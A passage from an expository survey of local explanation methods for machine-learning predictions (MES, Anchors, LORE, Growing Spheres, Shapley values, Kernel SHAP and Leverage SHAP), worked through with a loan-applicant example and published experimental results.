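Turner's opening example, about spending in two countries, joins two conditions with "and". The algorithms in the paper search for one threshold on one function, and neither of his experiments produces an "and" statement. The framework allows such statements, because someone could add functions that combine two conditions. The sample bound is no obstacle, because 300 yes/no statements make 44,850 pairs, which would raise n only from 129,099 to about 193,000. But the number of curves to compute would grow 150-fold, and with numerical features each pair would have two thresholds to search instead of one.

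The 2016 paper begins with the needs of analysts, but it doesn't test MES with users or compare it with LIME or any other method. Its two examples show that MES can produce statements that make sense to its designer, but not whether those statements would help a fraud analyst make better or faster decisions.

Turner also claims that MES is the first method to explain individual predictions of black-box models without reducing their accuracy, but Baehrens and colleagues' gradient method, published in a journal in 2010, already did this. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes the gradient method as a procedure that can explain the decisions of any classification method. MES may still be the first such method to explain a prediction with a single true statement chosen by a score, but Turner's claim is broader.

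### MES came before LIME

Turner first presented MES at a workshop on black-box learning and inference at NIPS, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The *Call for Papers* (2015) on the website of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines gives 2 October 2015 as the submission deadline and 12 December as the workshop date. The LIME paper came out later, in February 2016. Some later surveys get this order wrong. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), for example, lists Turner's work among the "extensions to LIME".

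The 2016 paper builds on Turner's own work from 2015, and its six references don't include LIME. The confusion may have arisen because the paper appeared after LIME, at a workshop in New York where LIME's creators also presented their position paper on model-agnostic interpretability. Guidotti and colleagues describe MES more accurately as "a similar approach".

Turner published another version, six pages long, at the 2016 IEEE workshop on machine learning for signal processing. MES seems to have had little practical use since then. Both surveys cover it in two or three sentences, and neither mentions anyone applying it to a new problem.

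## Rules and counterfactuals: Anchors, LORE and Growing Spheres

Neither LIME nor MES searches for conditions that guarantee the loan applicant's flag or for changes that would remove it. These answer two different questions, which different people tend to ask.

A condition is *sufficient* for a prediction if every input that meets it gets that prediction. A loan officer who wants to know how the model treats similar applicants needs a sufficient condition, such as "no checking account and past payment delays". The applicant probably cares more about a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the input that gets a different prediction. Here it could be the same applicant with a checking account.

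A rule and a counterfactual can involve different features. Suppose an applicant has no checking account (A), past payment delays (B) and another loan (C). "A and B" is sufficient for the flag, but the applicant would still be flagged without the payment delays, because of the other loan. Opening a checking account is the only single change that would remove the flag. So negating one condition of a sufficient rule doesn't always reverse the decision.

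Anchors searches for sufficient conditions, Growing Spheres for counterfactuals, and LORE for both.

### Precision, coverage and the threshold τ

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) designed Anchors to fix a problem with their earlier method, LIME, whose explanations don't show which other inputs they apply to. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", and a reader might wrongly expect the word to have the same effect in other reviews. An anchor for this sentence is the rule "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the model predicts positive". The rule captures the combined effect of the two words, which LIME's separate weights could not, and it applies only to reviews that contain both.

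Write R for a rule, x for the instance, f for the model and z for a probe. Two quantities describe the rule:

precision(R) = P(f(z) = f(x) | R is true of z)

coverage(R) = P(R is true of z)

Precision is the share of probes satisfying the rule R that get the same prediction as the instance. Coverage is the share of all probes that satisfy R. R is an anchor if it is true of the instance and its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Among the anchors, the method prefers the one with the highest coverage. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines a measure of sufficiency for explanations of any kind and shows that for anchors it equals precision.

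For tabular data, the method builds each probe by keeping the features named in the rule fixed and taking the remaining values from a row of a validation dataset.

The true precision is unknown, so the method estimates it from queries and requires the precision to be at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. *MAnchors* (2025) keeps this requirement and aims to speed up the search by reusing and adapting earlier rules.

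### How Anchors searches for a rule

An instance with 12 features has 4,095 possible rules, one for each non-empty selection of its feature values, and a long text has far too many to test. Anchors builds rules one condition at a time:

1. Start with the empty rule, which is true of every input.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one more condition that is true of the instance.
3. Discard any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far.
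4. Estimate the precision of the remaining candidates and keep the best ten.
5. Check whether any of these ten is an anchor, and record the one with the highest coverage.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates are left.

Step 3 is safe because adding a condition can never raise coverage. The method keeps several rules at each stage, which is called a *beam search*, because a search that kept only one could never drop a bad first condition. The search always ends because the rule that lists every feature value of the instance is an anchor, though a useless one.

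Most of the queries go into estimating precision. A fixed number of probes per candidate would waste queries on obviously poor rules and might be too few to separate the good ones. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use KL-LUCB, an algorithm for multi-armed bandit problems, where the goal is to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull draws one probe that satisfies the rule and queries the model. The pull counts as a win if the prediction matches the instance's.

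In its simplest form, KL-LUCB looks for a single best rule. It keeps an estimated precision for each candidate, with lower and upper confidence bounds. At each step it picks the candidate with the highest estimate (the leader) and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound (the rival), draws one probe for each, and updates their bounds. It stops when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. The leader's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, and extend the procedure to choose ten rules at a time.

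Choosing a good candidate doesn't establish that it reaches τ. If τ lies between a rule's lower and upper bounds, the method keeps drawing probes until it falls outside them. Suppose that every probe agrees with the instance. The KL in the algorithm's name stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a bound of this type, 59 agreeing probes would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that precision is above 0.95. The simpler Hoeffding bound, the type used in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier version of the method, would need 600. (These figures assume a single check. KL-LUCB checks repeatedly, so its bounds have to be somewhat wider.)

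Each explanation in the 2018 paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes. The guarantee applies to the rule's precision on the probe distribution, but not to its coverage. The beam search may discard the first part of a rule that would have applied more widely.

### Why Anchors reports two conditions and MES one

For the original loan applicant, with A and B but not C, these are all the possible rules, with their MES scores for comparison:

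| Rule | Precision | Coverage | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty rule) | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| not C | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.27 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| A and not C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| B and not C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| A, B and not C | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 |

At τ = 0.95, only "A and B" and "A, B and not C" qualify. Anchors reports "A and B" because its coverage is higher, while MES reports only A. From the Anchors rule, the applicant learns that the model flags everyone with no checking account and past payment delays.

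The scores are related by a short formula. If q is the share of all probes that the model flags, then for a flagged instance

S = coverage × (precision − q) / (q(1 − q)).

MES can therefore favor a less precise rule if its coverage is high enough. Moving from "A and B" to A reduces the excess of precision over q from 0.625 to 0.375, but coverage doubles, so the score rises. Anchors requires precision of at least τ, however much coverage a less precise rule would add. With τ set to 0.7, it would also report A.

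The difference matters more when alerts are rare. In the earlier fraud example, the statement that held for 90% of the alerts and 10% of the other transactions scored 0.8, but its precision is below 1%, so Anchors would reject it. The statement that held for 30% of the alerts and no other transactions has a precision of 100%, so Anchors would accept it, although its coverage is 0.03%.

### A test with simulated users

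Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether someone could use an explanation of one prediction to predict the model's output for other people. They used three tabular datasets: adult (whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year), recidivism (whether a released prisoner is arrested again) and lending (whether a loan turns out bad). On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. Boosted trees are a sequence of small decision trees whose outputs the model adds up.

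They then explained the predictions for a validation set and had a simulated user apply each explanation to a separate test set. With an anchor, the user made a prediction only where the rule was true. With LIME, the user applied the linear surrogate to every test case, however far it was from the explained instance. The user's precision is the percentage of these predictions that matched the model's.

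In a second version of the LIME test, the user made a prediction only when the surrogate's output was above a threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues tuned the threshold on the test set so that LIME reached the same precision as Anchors, then compared how many cases each method covered.

| Dataset and model | Precision, Anchors (%) | Precision, LIME on all cases (%) | Coverage, Anchors (%) | Coverage, LIME at equal precision (%) |
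|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Adult, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Adult, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Recidivism, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Lending, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
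| Lending, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Lending, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The figures of 96.2% and 81.0% for boosted trees on the adult data are not directly comparable, because the anchor user made predictions for about a tenth of the cases and the LIME user for all of them. At equal precision, LIME covered more cases in five of the nine combinations. Users could not match the precision this way in practice, because the right threshold varied from 67% to 91% and finding it required the test answers. The advantage of Anchors is that the user can see where the rule applies without tuning anything.

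Two of the precisions are slightly below 95%, which suggests that a guarantee on the probes doesn't carry over exactly to new data. The low coverage means that one anchor reveals little about the model as a whole. For boosted trees on the recidivism data, a random anchor covered 4.8% of the test set, but ten anchors chosen to maximize their combined coverage of the validation set covered about half of the test set. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on 26 students.

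### Where anchors become long or arbitrary

If the instance is close to the model's decision boundary, changing almost any feature can change the prediction, so the rule has to fix most of them. In an example that Ribeiro and colleagues take from the adult data, the model gave a married man of about 30 a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. His anchor has nine conditions, out of only 12 features, including his country, race, occupation and level of education. It is correct, but it applies to few other people and shows little except that the case was close. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be preferable in such cases. The same problem can arise with very rare classes.

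Confident predictions have a different problem. Many short rules may reach τ, and the choice among them is partly random. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, studied this in the Anchors software for text. By default, the software looks for the shortest anchor rather than the one with the highest coverage, which takes a lot of computation to find. In each probe, each word outside the anchor has a probability of one half of being replaced with a meaningless placeholder. The 2018 paper instead describes replacing words with similar ones.

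Lopardo and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, an idealised version of Anchors adds words in order of their coefficient times a weight that is higher for rarer words. On three sets of reviews, they compared these predicted words with the anchors that the software returned for a logistic model. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. For predictions with a probability below 0.75, it was 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59, respectively. They attribute the low overlap on confident predictions to the random choice among many valid anchors. They found a similar pattern in neural networks when they used the network's gradient in place of the coefficients.

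A word can also drop out of an anchor because it is repeated. Suppose a model rates a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs m times, a probe removes every occurrence with probability 1/2^m, so the rule "contains 'good'" has a precision of 1 − 1/2^m. With four occurrences the precision is 0.938, and the anchor must include both words. With five it is 0.969, which is above the 0.95 threshold, so the anchor omits "very" even though the model's positive rating still depends on it. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this with the software.

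### Checking anchors by logic

With access to the model's internals, one can test whether a rule is sufficient without drawing any probes. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) translated boosted trees into logical formulas, then used an automated solver to search for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. The solver either finds such a counterexample or proves that none exists.

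In the introductory example, the model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explains this prediction with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset also satisfies this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The repaired rule is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail".

They repeated the check for every distinct instance in five datasets, using models with 50 trees per class:

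| Dataset | Anchors rules with a counterexample (%) | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7 | 2.2 | 9.0 |

COMPAS is a dataset about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The lending result is so much better, probably because the credit score alone can determine many of those predictions.

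Ignatiev and colleagues also checked LIME's most important features as if they formed a rule. These rules failed less often than anchors on four of the five datasets, but LIME had the advantage of receiving the length of a correct explanation in advance.

A single counterexample doesn't show that an anchor has missed its target, because at τ = 0.95 up to 5% of the probes that satisfy the rule can get a different prediction. The solver also considers inputs that may never occur in practice. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) still argues that the check is fair, because Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor as a rule that makes changes to the other features irrelevant. But they also write, more cautiously, that the prediction is "(almost) always the same" where the rule holds. The counterexamples show that users shouldn't treat an anchor as a guarantee, but they don't show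 how often anchors fail.

*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) measures the precision of the rules Anchors produces for decision trees. With the usual precision target of 0.95, Anchors failed to produce rules that were both precise and short, whether it sampled from the data distribution or uniformly. The rules also often included features that played no part in the tree's decision.

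For the loan applicant, the rule is easy to check exactly because only two combinations satisfy "A and B". The model flags both, so the rule is sufficient.

### LORE: a rule and its counterfactuals from one tree

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) proposes LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations), which fits a decision tree to probes around the instance. It then extracts from the tree a rule and the changes that would reverse the decision.

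LORE generates its probes with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. It runs the algorithm twice, once for probes with the same prediction as the instance and once for probes with the opposite prediction. This gives the tree similar numbers of both. Each run starts with copies of the instance and repeats three operations for ten generations:

1. Select the probes with the highest fitness.
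2. Swap the values of two features between some pairs of probes.
3. Replace some values with random ones drawn from the data.

In the run for matching predictions, the fitness of a probe z is

I[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x],

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A probe scores well if it gets the right prediction and is close to the instance without being identical to it. The other run rewards f(z) ≠ f(x) instead. Guidotti and colleagues use about 1,000 probes in total.

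To explain a prediction, LORE follows the instance from the top of the tree to a leaf, and the conditions along this path form the rule. It then examines every path that leads to the opposite prediction and keeps those with the fewest conditions that the instance fails. In one example, the tree predicts that a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 will be refused a loan, and the rule is "aged 25 or under, a clerk, and income of 900 or less". One path to approval requires only an income above 900, and another requires only a different job. LORE reports both and drops the paths that need two changes.

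For the loan applicant, suppose the tree learns from all eight combinations of A, B and C. It splits first on A, the most informative feature. B and C are then equally good choices. If the tree splits on B next, the applicant's path gives the rule "A and B". If it splits on C instead, the path gives "A, not C and B", which is also correct but longer. An applicant who read the longer rule might think that having no other loan contributed to the flag. Both trees give having a checking account and having no payment delays as the counterfactuals.

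The genetic search could make this worse. Apart from the instance itself, the fittest flagged combination has A, B and C all true, and the fittest unflagged ones have only A or only B true. If the search kept just these three, a single split on C would separate them perfectly, and the tree would wrongly classify the applicant as not risky. Random changes normally keep the probes more varied, and eight combinations are an extreme case, but this possible error is a reason to check that the tree agrees with the model on the instance.

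Guidotti and colleagues checked this on three datasets with three kinds of model. On average, the tree and the model agreed on the instance in 96% of cases. But when they changed an instance as a counterfactual rule required, the model agreed with the tree's new prediction only 59% of the time, so about four in ten of the suggested changes would not have reversed the model's decision. The other ways of generating probes that they tried scored between 35% and 50%. A user could avoid most of the harm by querying the model on each suggested change before showing it to anyone.

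The comparisons with other methods favour LORE, though less clearly than Guidotti and colleagues claim. LORE's tree matched the model on the instance more often than LIME did in six of nine combinations of dataset and model, and less often in the other three. Its rules were about as precise as anchors and had higher coverage. Unlike Anchors, LORE doesn't need numerical features to be divided into ranges beforehand. Guidotti and colleagues call LORE "parameter-free", meaning that the user doesn't have to choose τ or a number of features, but they had to choose the number of probes, the number of generations and the mutation rate themselves.

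Some counterfactuals are useless as advice. In an example from the COMPAS data, LORE explains a defendant's high-risk rating by age, race and record, and one of its counterfactual rules lowers the rating by changing the defendant's race. The defendant can't act on this, but someone auditing the model for discrimination would want to know.

### Growing Spheres: searching outwards from the instance

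Growing Spheres searches for a counterfactual directly, without fitting a tree. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed it for users who have access to the model's outputs but to no data except the instance. The counterfactual it returns is a point that the model has already classified differently from the instance, so it is certain to change the prediction, whereas a counterfactual from LORE may not.

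The aim is to find an input e with a different prediction and the lowest cost,

c(x, e) = ‖x − e‖₂ + γ‖x − e‖₀.

The first term is the straight-line distance, with all features scaled to the same range. The second is the number of features that differ, weighted by γ. Finding the exact minimum is difficult, so the method handles the two terms one after the other.

Growing Spheres begins by drawing probes evenly from a small ball around the instance, 10,000 of them in the experiments. If any probe gets a different prediction from the instance, the ball is too large to locate the nearest boundary, so the method halves the radius until none does. It then draws probes from successive thin shells, moving outwards, until the prediction changes, and keeps the closest probe with the new prediction.

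This probe usually differs from the instance in every feature, which would make a poor explanation. The method therefore restores the original values one at a time, starting with the smallest change, and stops just before the original prediction would return. This is quick, but it can leave unnecessary changes in place because the method doesn't try restoring the remaining features.

Laugel and colleagues applied Growing Spheres to a random forest that uses 58 features to predict whether an article on the news site Mashable will get more than 1,400 shares. The model predicted that an article about the White House hiring coders would not. Adding 2,016 shares to the least popular Mashable article the piece referred to, and 913 to a measure of how popular the piece's keywords were, reversed the prediction. Across 11,893 test articles, 80% of the explanations changed nine features or fewer, and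 none changed more than 17.

The loan model's features are yes or no, so there are no spheres to search, but one can test each change on its own, then pairs of changes. Opening a checking account removes the flag, and so does removing the payment delays, but adding another loan has no effect. Both successful changes are equally close to the applicant, so a method that returns one counterfactual would have to pick between them arbitrarily. With many numerical features, sampling can also miss the closest counterfactual, because ten thousand probes leave most directions in a 58-dimensional space untested.

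### Counterfactuals that no data support

Growing Spheres can return an input that makes no sense. In a test on handwritten digits, a 9 altered so that the model classified it as an 8 still looked like a 9 with some noise. Laugel and colleagues accepted this in 2017 because they wanted to explain the model rather than the world.

Two years later they were more worried about counterfactuals from regions where the classifier had no training data. A classifier has to give an answer even there, so such a counterfactual may reflect an accident of training. Their example is a doctor whose diagnostic tool produces an explanation that matches no known medical case.

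In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without the prediction changing along the way. An isolated pocket of "not risky" predictions with no real applicants in it would contain only unjustified counterfactuals. To test whether a counterfactual is justified, they query the model at many points and look for a chain of small steps between points with the same prediction that connects the counterfactual to a training example.

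They searched around each test instance, as far as the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class. The share of instances with at least one unjustified counterfactual in this area ranged from 29%, for a support vector machine on the Boston housing data, to 81%, for a random forest on recidivism data. A random forest on the Boston data had a share of 63%, so the risk depends on the model as well as the data.

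A method can still return a justified counterfactual when there are unjustified ones nearby. Laugel and colleagues tested this on the most exposed instances, where more than a quarter of the surrounding counterfactuals were unjustified. On the housing and recidivism data, 84% to 94% of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were justified, as were 98% to 100% of those from a version of LORE adapted to return single examples. Results were worse on two small demonstration datasets, with a low of 63% for Growing Spheres. Laugel and colleagues suggest that LORE does better because it minimises the number of changed features rather than the distance, so its counterfactuals can lie further from the instance, beyond the small pockets.

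An unjustified counterfactual is still accurate about the model, which does give a different prediction at that point. But it can mislead people who use it as advice or as evidence of what the model learned from its data. Checking whether a counterfactual is justified requires the training data, which the intended users of Growing Spheres don't have.

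## Shapley-value methods: dividing a prediction among the features

The loan model outputs 1 for our applicant, who has no checking account (A), past payment delays (B) and no other loan. Its average output over all eight combinations of the three features' values is 3/8. Shapley-value methods explain the 5/8 difference by dividing it among the features. A feature's share can be negative, but the shares add up to 5/8.

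The rule for dividing the gap between an instance's prediction and the average prediction comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn something together could split it fairly when some contribute more than others. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied his solution to single predictions, treating the instance's feature values as the players and the gap as their earnings.

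### The value of a set of known features

Suppose we know only some of the applicant's features, and call this set T. Let v(T) be the model's average output when the features in T have the applicant's values and the others take random values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat all combinations of the unknown values as equally likely, as in the loan example.

| Known features (T) | v(T) |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
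| A | 3/4 |
| B | 1/2 |
| no other loan | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and no other loan | 1/2 |
| B and no other loan | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

How much a feature adds depends on what we already know. If we learn about the payment delays first, the expected output rises from 3/8 to 1/2. If we learn about them last, it rises from 1/2 to 1. The *Shapley value* of a feature is its average contribution over all the orders in which we could learn the features. Three features have six orders:

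| Order | A | B | No other loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, no other loan | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A, no other loan, B | 3/8 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| B, A, no other loan | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B, no other loan, A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| No other loan, A, B | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| No other loan, B, A | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average** | **5/12** | **7/24** | **−1/12** |

The averages sum to 5/8, which is 1 − 3/8. With d features, the general formula is

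φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every set T that doesn't contain feature i, and |T| is the number of features in T. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko went through all the sets of features because two earlier general methods, both from 2008, changed only one feature at a time. Those methods share the weakness of greedy removal in the LIME experiments. For "1 or 1", they assign a contribution of zero to both values, because masking either one leaves the result at 1. The Shapley values are 1/8 each, which add up to the gap between 1 and the average result of 3/4. The one-at-a-time approach is still used, now called feature ablation. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) chose it for their benchmark, alongside LIME, because it is widely used (*Evaluating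 Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*).

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every set get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

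### Why LIME's coefficients are different

LIME's coefficients for the applicant, fitted with equal weights on all eight combinations, differ from the Shapley values partly in scale. LIME compares probes that match the applicant on a feature with probes that don't, while a Shapley value compares knowing the feature with not knowing it. Here an unknown feature still matches the applicant half the time, so halving LIME's coefficients puts the two on the same scale.

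| Feature | LIME coefficient | Half of it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.292 |
| No other loan | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.083 |
| Sum | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

A feature's contribution when we learn its value first is exactly half its LIME coefficient. Adding these contributions to the average of 0.375 gives 0.75, the surrogate's value for the applicant. The model's output is 1, and the remaining 0.25 comes from features acting in combination, which LIME's linear surrogate can't represent.

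Štrumbelj and Kononenko define an *interaction* as what a set of features contributes beyond the contributions of its individual features and smaller subsets. They show that the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features in it. In the loan example, every interaction that raises the output includes the payment delays, so the delays get two thirds of the missing 0.25, which raises their share from 0.125 to 0.292.

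A linear model has no interactions to split, so each feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Even a feature with a large coefficient contributes nothing if its value is average. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) gives the example 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3, the contributions are 1 and −1.

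### Sampling the orders

An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, and d features have 2^d sets. That is eight for the loan model, about a million for 20 features and over a billion for 30. Each v is itself an average over many possible inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid both problems by sampling. To estimate the Shapley value of feature i, they

1. draw a random order of the features and a random input y;
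2. make a probe with the instance's values for i and every feature before it in the order, and y's values for the rest;
3. make a second probe that differs only in having y's value for i;
4. query the model on both probes and subtract the second output from the first;
5. repeat this m times and average the differences.

Suppose the feature is payment delays and the random applicant has a checking account, no delays and no other loan. The order is checking account, then payment delays, then other loan. The first probe has no account, payment delays and no other loan, so the model flags it. The second is the same but without the delays, so the model doesn't flag it, and the difference is 1. If payment delays had come first, both probes would have had a checking account and the difference would have been 0. The average over many draws approaches 7/24.

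In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature put 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true values, however many features there are. Each sample takes two queries, so nine features would need over a million queries. The worst case assumes a variance of 1, which real models seldom approach. For the payment delays the variance is about 0.21, so fewer than 14,000 samples would be enough. In experiments on synthetic data, Štrumbelj and Kononenko found that about a thousand samples per feature gave reasonably low errors. But on heart-rhythm data with 279 features, explaining one prediction of a boosted model took more than an hour on their laptop.

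Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2014 version lets the unknown features follow any distribution in which they are independent. After a first estimate of each feature's variance, it also gives each further sample to the feature whose expected error it reduces most. This allocation helped considerably more than their other refinement, which replaces random draws with a sequence that covers the space more evenly.

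### Kernel SHAP: Shapley values from LIME's regression

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME's surrogate and the Shapley values have the same form: a constant plus one number per feature. They call their version of the Shapley values SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They then worked out which settings would make a regression like LIME's return them. The result is Kernel SHAP, which gives a row of ones and zeros with k ones the weight

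π(z′) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of k features. Unlike LIME's kernel, which favours probes near the instance, this one gives the most weight to rows with very few or very many known features. With ten features, a row with one or nine known features has 70 times the weight of a row with five.

When k is 0 or d, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must be exact in those two cases. The constant must therefore equal the average output, and the constant plus all the attributions must equal the model's output for the instance.

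| Choice | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | weighted squared error | weighted squared error |
| Weights | exponential kernel with a width to set | the formula above, with no width |
| Complexity term Ω | at most K features | zero, so every feature gets a number |
| Fit at the instance | approximate | exact |
| Meaning of a 0 for tabular data | a value unlike the instance's | an unknown value |

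According to Lundberg and Lee, the choice of kernel, loss and Ω determines whether the regression returns Shapley values. Of LIME's choices for these three, they keep only the squared error. In the loan example, the last row of the table matters most. If a 0 means "unknown" and the rest of LIME's fit is unchanged, the coefficients are already 0.41, 0.28 and −0.09. With three features, the kernel gives all six intermediate rows the same weight, 1/3.

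With the constraints in place, we can solve the regression by hand. The solution is three numbers that add up to 5/8. A's number should be close to both 3/8 and 1/2, its contributions when we learn it first and last. The targets are 1/8 and 1/2 for B, and −1/8 and 0 for "no other loan". The midpoints are 7/16, 5/16 and −1/16, which add up to 1/16 too much. Subtracting a third of the excess from each gives 5/12 for A, 7/24 for B and −1/12 for "no other loan".

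Each query now helps to estimate the Shapley values of all the features at once. In tests on two decision trees, one using all ten features and the other using only three of 100, Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries than sampling feature orders did, particularly when they put a penalty back into the regression. LIME's values could differ a lot from the Shapley values, because LIME estimates a different quantity.

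### Estimators with error guarantees

Kernel SHAP also has to sample when there are many features, and for years nobody had proved a bound on the error of its estimates after a given number of samples. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changes how it samples and proves such a bound for the new version, Leverage SHAP.

A *leverage score* measures how much one row matters to a regression. Musco and Witter prove that here the score of a set of k of the d features is 1/C(d, k). Their method can therefore pick a size from 1 to d − 1 uniformly at random, and then a random set of that size. Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large sets more often. With ten features, it would draw sets of one feature nearly three times as often as sets of five.

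The number of evaluations of v that Leverage SHAP needs grows roughly as d log d + d/ε for a fixed probability of success. The squared error of the estimates, summed over the features, is then at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. The factor γ measures how badly the best additive fit misses the values of v. It is 0 for a model without interactions and about 0.33 for the loan applicant. In the Leverage SHAP experiments, errors grew with γ for all the regression-based methods, so models with strong interactions seem harder to explain this way.

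On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the standard software. For example, with ten evaluations per feature on the adult income data, the mean relative squared error was 0.0042 instead of 0.0104. A simpler trick, which the standard software already uses, made a bigger difference: whenever the method samples a set of features, it also takes the set of all the others. This cut the error to about a quarter or less. (The released code for Leverage SHAP also fixes the number of sets of each size, so the proof doesn't apply to it word for word.)

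Musco and Witter report that Chen and colleagues have since proved guarantees for Kernel SHAP itself, in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (2025). These guarantees take v as given, but if v is an average over random values, each evaluation of it can require many queries to the model.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP software's scores with exact Shapley values for models simple enough to allow the calculation. The scores essentially never matched the exact values, and the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. The exact values assume that all inputs are equally likely, so some of the mismatch may come from SHAP treating unknown features differently.

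### What it means for a feature to be unknown

In the loan example, the features are independent, so we can't infer anything about one from the others. Real features are usually related. When we know that an applicant has payment delays, we therefore have to choose whether to give the unknown features values typical of applicants with payment delays or values typical of everyone.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the first choice *conditional* and the second *interventional*. Datta, Sen and Zick chose the second in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). They borrowed the idea of an intervention from causal inference. Their method, QII, replaces the unknown features with independent draws to break their correlations with the known ones. QII covers more than feature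 attribution, but Lundberg and Lee describe its way of estimating Shapley values as nearly identical to the sampling of orders.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, but they assume independent features to make Kernel SHAP practical, so the software computes something closer to the interventional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the correctness of Kernel SHAP as dependent on how v is defined.

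The choice can change an explanation even if the model stays the same. Suppose the bank's data gain a fourth column, "received a reminder letter", which always has the same value as "payment delays" and which the model ignores. With the interventional v, the letter gets 0 and the other shares don't change. With the conditional v, knowing about the letter is as good as knowing about the delays, and the shares become:

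| Feature | Without the letter | With the letter, conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.417 | 0.448 |
| Payment delays | 0.292 | 0.115 |
| Reminder letter | – | 0.115 |
| No other loan | −0.083 | −0.052 |

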